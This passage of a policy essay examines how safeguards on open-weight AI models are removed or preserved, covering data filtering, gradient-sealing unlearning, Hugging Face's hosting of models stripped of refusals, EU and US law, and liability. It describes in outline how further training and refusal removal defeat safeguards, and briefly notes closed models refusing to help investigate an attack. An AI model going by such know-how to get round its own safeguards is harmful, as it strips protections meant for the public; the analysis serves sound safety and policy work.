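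Hosting therefore mostly delays misuse, and how much the delay helps depends on the danger. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, a six-month delay lets defenders fix many of them before attackers have an equally good model. The same delay helps much less against instructions for making a toxin, because they will work just as well later.

### Safeguards that survive further training

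A developer that releases a model's weights can try to make the model itself hard to misuse. The deployer then has no separate safeguard to switch off to save running costs, although the model may lose some ability.

Filtering the training data has given the most durable results so far. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a filtered model connected to a search engine is less safe than one without search access.

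Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) explains that the company removed pornography and known child abuse images from the training data for its FLUX.2 image generators, then trained the models further to suppress sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The testing company Cinder tried nearly 4,000 prompts on these models and on competitors'. This further training reduced failures by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and the finished models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight image models.

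Black Forest Labs commissioned these tests, which did not measure how well the safeguards survive modification. The company expects removing the safeguards to take more skill, data and computing than with other models, which is plausible but unproven. Their durability matters most for the two smallest FLUX.2 models, released under Apache 2.0. That licence doesn't require a filter, so the safeguards in the weights may be the only ones a user has.

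Other researchers are trying to make a model resist learning a forbidden subject at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, first explain why earlier methods fall short. "Unlearning" trains a model to stop giving certain answers. But further training depends on the gradient, which shows how each weight should change to make a wanted answer more likely. A model can know nothing about a subject and still have a large gradient there, in which case it learns quickly. For one small training step, the gain in forbidden ability is at most about

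$$\eta L \lVert g_S \rVert,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $L$ is how sharply the ability responds to changes in the weights, and $g_S$ is the part of the gradient that affects it. Unlearning lowers the ability the model starts with, but nothing in the method makes $g_S$ small.

The researchers tested this on a small language model that had never seen a set of facts about 20 invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods, each of which kept at least 95% of the model's ordinary ability. They then trained every version on further facts about the same authors. One version's score for reproducing the facts rose from 0.112 to 0.326. Another looked safer at release, with a score of 0.032, but its score rose to 0.257, a slightly larger increase.

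One method relies on the fact that when a unit in a neural network has an input far below zero, it outputs almost nothing, and training can hardly change the weights that feed it. Researchers first train a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden material to see which units it uses to learn that material. They then train the original model so that the material drives those units' inputs far below zero, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities.

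Li and colleagues found that this method resisted further training better than existing unlearning methods on two standard tests. The amount of protection it gives is less clear. In a preliminary experiment, they blocked learning through the 10% of units most involved, and the model still gained about three-quarters as much as before. The finished method may do better, but its formula covers only one training step, and a determined person can take thousands.

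Under their definition of success, a developer would have to promise that no attack from a chosen class can raise the forbidden ability above one limit while keeping ordinary ability above another, and that the defence itself reduces ordinary ability by no more than a set amount. How much protection this promise gives depends on which attacks the class includes, since people who download the model can try methods the developer never considered.

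Gomes proposes moving the control into hardware. A chip could record training runs and limit the computing available to unverified runs, so changing the software alone would not evade the control. But chips already in use lack this feature, and removing refusals from a small model takes very little computing. Gomes also acknowledges that a chip that reports what its owner computes would threaten civil liberties.

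### What Hugging Face removes

Most people who use a model with its safeguards removed did not remove them themselves. If model-sharing platforms refused to host such models, these users would have to remove the safeguards on their own or look elsewhere, and many would not bother.

Hugging Face, the largest such platform, already restricts some models. Its terms prohibit content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk of people using their content to produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas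 labels this a duty for Australian users. None of these clauses bans a model just because it no longer refuses requests.

In November 2026 the news site Transformer examined how Hugging Face applies the policy, and *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) summarises the findings. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other unrestricted models from the same uploader stayed online, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. The platform also carried a model described as successfully tested at writing ransomware.

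The removal suggests that Hugging Face judges a model mainly by its stated purpose. If so, an uploader could keep a model online by describing it more blandly, without changing its weights. But the ransomware claim seems to fall within the ban as written, so the company apparently also misses or tolerates some clear breaches.

Hugging Face told CBS News that it moderates continuously and regularly acts on content that breaks its policy. When a reporter asked in 2025 about tools for making sexual deepfakes, a spokesperson invited people to report such content, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Reports alone are unlikely to keep up with new uploads. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models without safeguards in September 2026, and found that altered versions of popular models appear within three days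 of release.

Hugging Face's record on deepfakes also shows that practice can fall far behind a written rule. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) names consent as a core value. *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that researchers found most of the models they investigated would generate non-consensual deepfakes.

When one platform tightens its rules, users can move models to another. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organised to save the models and uploaded copies to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A ban would work better if the main platforms adopted it together, but even then it would deter casual users much more than determined ones.

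NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face may be changing the platform's incentives. Stokel-Walker considers Hugging Face's content policy a more pressing issue since the purchase. NVIDIA profits when people run more models, but a company its size also has more to lose from a scandal or lawsuit than a startup does.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

A law can impose the same duty on every competitor, so a company that keeps a safeguard doesn't lose customers to one that drops it. The EU's AI Act does this mainly for providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose model and place it on the EU market.

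As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. Since 2 August 2025, providers of such models have had to document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model free of charge under a free and open-source licence is exempt from most of the documentation.

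The Act requires safeguards against misuse only for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The provider must test such a model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-weight models are not exempt from these duties.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU completed in July 2025. Under the code, safeguards for models with systemic risk should be robust enough to withstand attempts to defeat them, including by further training, and providers should consider how they will release the model. A guard model that downloaders can leave out would do little to meet the robustness requirement. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages safeguards before release and clear warnings to later users because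 developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release.

The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine under the Act is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act has much less effect on people who modify models. They take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, and the Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals takes almost no computing by comparison. Gomes calls this a blind spot because the threshold misses the most dangerous changes.

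The Commission may be able to get around the threshold, which is only a rule of thumb according to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing every refusal from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. If that argument succeeded, whoever removed the refusals would have to meet all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision. Even if the Commission won, the ruling would mostly affect companies that sell altered models, because a regulator would struggle to find an anonymous uploader.

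These provisions don't require a company that runs an open-weight model to put a guard beside it, although other parts of the Act may cover the finished product if its use is risky enough. Adding a duty for such companies alone might lead developers to invest less in safety, as happens in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

### State laws in the United States

A narrow California law directly addresses the removal of one safeguard, the latent disclosure. This is a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio that identifies the system that made them. Since 2 August 2026, developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users have had to include it (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026).

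California requires a developer that licenses its system to another company to include a contract term that the marking function be kept. If the developer learns that the customer has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system. NVIDIA voluntarily gave up this kind of clause, whereas California makes developers include and enforce it. The state can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that ignored a known breach for a month would risk about $150,000.

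The 96 hours start only when the developer discovers the change, according to the statute's text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*, so the law may encourage some companies not to check for changes. The contract duty also seems hard to reconcile with a licence such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the software and doesn't let the developer end the licence for that reason.

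From January 2027, the law also covers platforms that offer model weights for download. LexBlog quotes the definition, which appears to include Hugging Face. These platforms must not knowingly offer a system that leaves out the mark. Morgan Lewis's list of penalties covers developers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but doesn't mention these hosting platforms. SB 1000, a bill before the legislature in August 2026, would extend the law to systems with fewer users and shorten the deadline for revoking a licence to 72 hours.

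Lawmakers could apply the law's structure to a guard model by requiring a contract, setting a deadline for enforcement and banning the knowing distribution of altered copies. The law itself does not cover text or require anyone to block harmful content. Checking compliance would be harder for a guard model than for a published image, which anyone can inspect for a mark.

New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers' safety practices. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires them to have safety plans and to report threatening incidents within 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025). LexisNexis' *NY's New AI Safety Bill & More* (2025) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will also require independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson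 Sonsini. An audit makes it harder for a developer to quietly abandon a published promise, but it doesn't stop someone from downloading a model and altering it.

Federal law could override some of these rules. In June 2026, two members of Congress published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how AI models are developed but let them regulate how people use AI, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. States might then still be able to require safeguards in finished products, but not testing before a model is released.

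### Liability and insurance

Liability changes the decision rule by making a company pay for harm to other people. In the earlier example, the cheaper guard cost a company $700 a month and prevented an average of $50,000 a month in damage to strangers. The company would gain from keeping the guard if it expected to pay for more than 1.4% of that damage. Courts therefore don't have to hold companies liable in every case, as long as companies take the threat seriously.

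As Gomes notes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make a company liable for deploying a model with a guard removed if the product was defective and injured someone. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a business, so an enthusiast who shares an altered model for free would not be liable under it. Victims may also struggle to prove that a missing guard caused their injury, particularly when a criminal used the model.

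Liability works poorly for the worst disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose the $50,000 is the average from a 1 in 20,000 chance each month of a $1 billion disaster. A company with $2 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $100 a month, and it would save $700 by removing the guard.

Compulsory insurance could strengthen a company's incentive to keep its safeguards. An insurer that had to pay for the full damage would charge far more to cover a company without a safeguard, and the company would pay the difference in its regular premiums. The insurer would need to check that the safeguard stayed on, much as Germany's accident insurers inspect machines, and it would need enough data on rare disasters to set a sensible price.

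Business partners can apply pressure without going to court. Civitai banned models of real people because payment processors demanded changes, according to 404 Media. The site benefited from the ban because it could keep taking payments. Such pressure works quickly, but it has no effect on someone who gives models away, and a payment company can also use it against lawful content that it dislikes.

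Large buyers can also give suppliers a reason to keep safeguards. A public agency, for example, can make a working safeguard a condition of its contract. The agency has to test the service throughout the contract, because a supplier could switch the safeguard off after signing.

Making the original developer liable is more controversial. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of very large models to test them and certify that they were unlikely to cause major harm. Critics argued that the extra liability would discourage Meta and others from releasing open weights, which many startups rely on. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* agreed that the bill could have this effect. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The governor vetoed the bill. Making deployers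 liable avoids much of this problem, because liability falls on the company that removes a safeguard and the developer can still publish its model.

### Cheaper safeguards need less enforcement

Developers can also make a safeguard less burdensome, as Anthropic did with its probe and with auto mode. If $b$ is zero, this only delays the point at which removing the safeguard becomes worthwhile, but it helps much more when some legal risk already exists.

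In the earlier example, the original guard cost $2,500 a month, including false refusals. It would be worth keeping only if the company expected to pay for at least 5% of the $50,000 in damage. For the cheapest and most accurate version, at $250 a month, 0.5% would be enough. Cutting the cost tenfold therefore lets a court system that is ten times less effective give the company the same incentive to keep the guard. Stronger legal duties would likewise make more expensive guards worth keeping.

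Testing can also be cheap. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that its benchmark costs about $500. The organisation wants governments and developers to fund independent benchmarks, which would help deployers choose a good guard without running their own studies. A benchmark that measures how often guards miss harmful content would also need to include harmless requests, or developers could score well by refusing almost everything.

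### Who bears the burden

Tech Against Terrorism also wants public repositories to ban models stripped of their safeguards. Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations are incompatible with open research and could make the wider ecosystem less safe. He argues that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, noting that in July closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate an attack.

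That example supports access to open-weight models more clearly than access to altered ones, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in place of models that refused. Still, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom 何 quotes, accepts that altered models help professionals investigate weaknesses, but sees obvious risks in giving them away. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risks, because nobody can control a model after its release.

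Evidence of actual harm is limited. Tech Against Terrorism found no use of these models by terrorists or extremist groups apart from one extremist chatbot. Its benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the user could carry out an attack. But removing the safeguards is hardly selective. One version of Llama 3.1 scored 97 out of 100 before the alteration and about 3 afterwards. A security researcher who wants help with malicious code gets a model that will also help plan an attack on a crowd.

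Gomes objects that restrictions can move risk instead of reducing it. People who can't get a model legally may turn to unofficial copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody monitors them. In a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools. The survey shows that people evade workplace bans, but it didn't measure how many would go to the same trouble to find an altered model after a platform removed it.

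The objection that restrictions concentrate power is strongest against hosting, which lets a few companies decide what everyone else may ask. It is weaker against a rule that only stops platforms from distributing altered copies, because people could still download the original weights, run them privately and adapt them to their work. Hadley says his organisation isn't asking for an end to open-weight releases. As a compromise, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi suggests that developers study ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A toxicology laboratory could then get frank answers about poisons from a model that still refuses to help with a bombing.

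Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's weights only after a rigorous assessment has shown that they can manage the risks, and that they restrict access to more dangerous models. This would spare users of ordinary models any extra burden. But someone would have to set the limits and judge the evidence, and if developers did this themselves, they would be choosing which competitors and researchers could use their best models.
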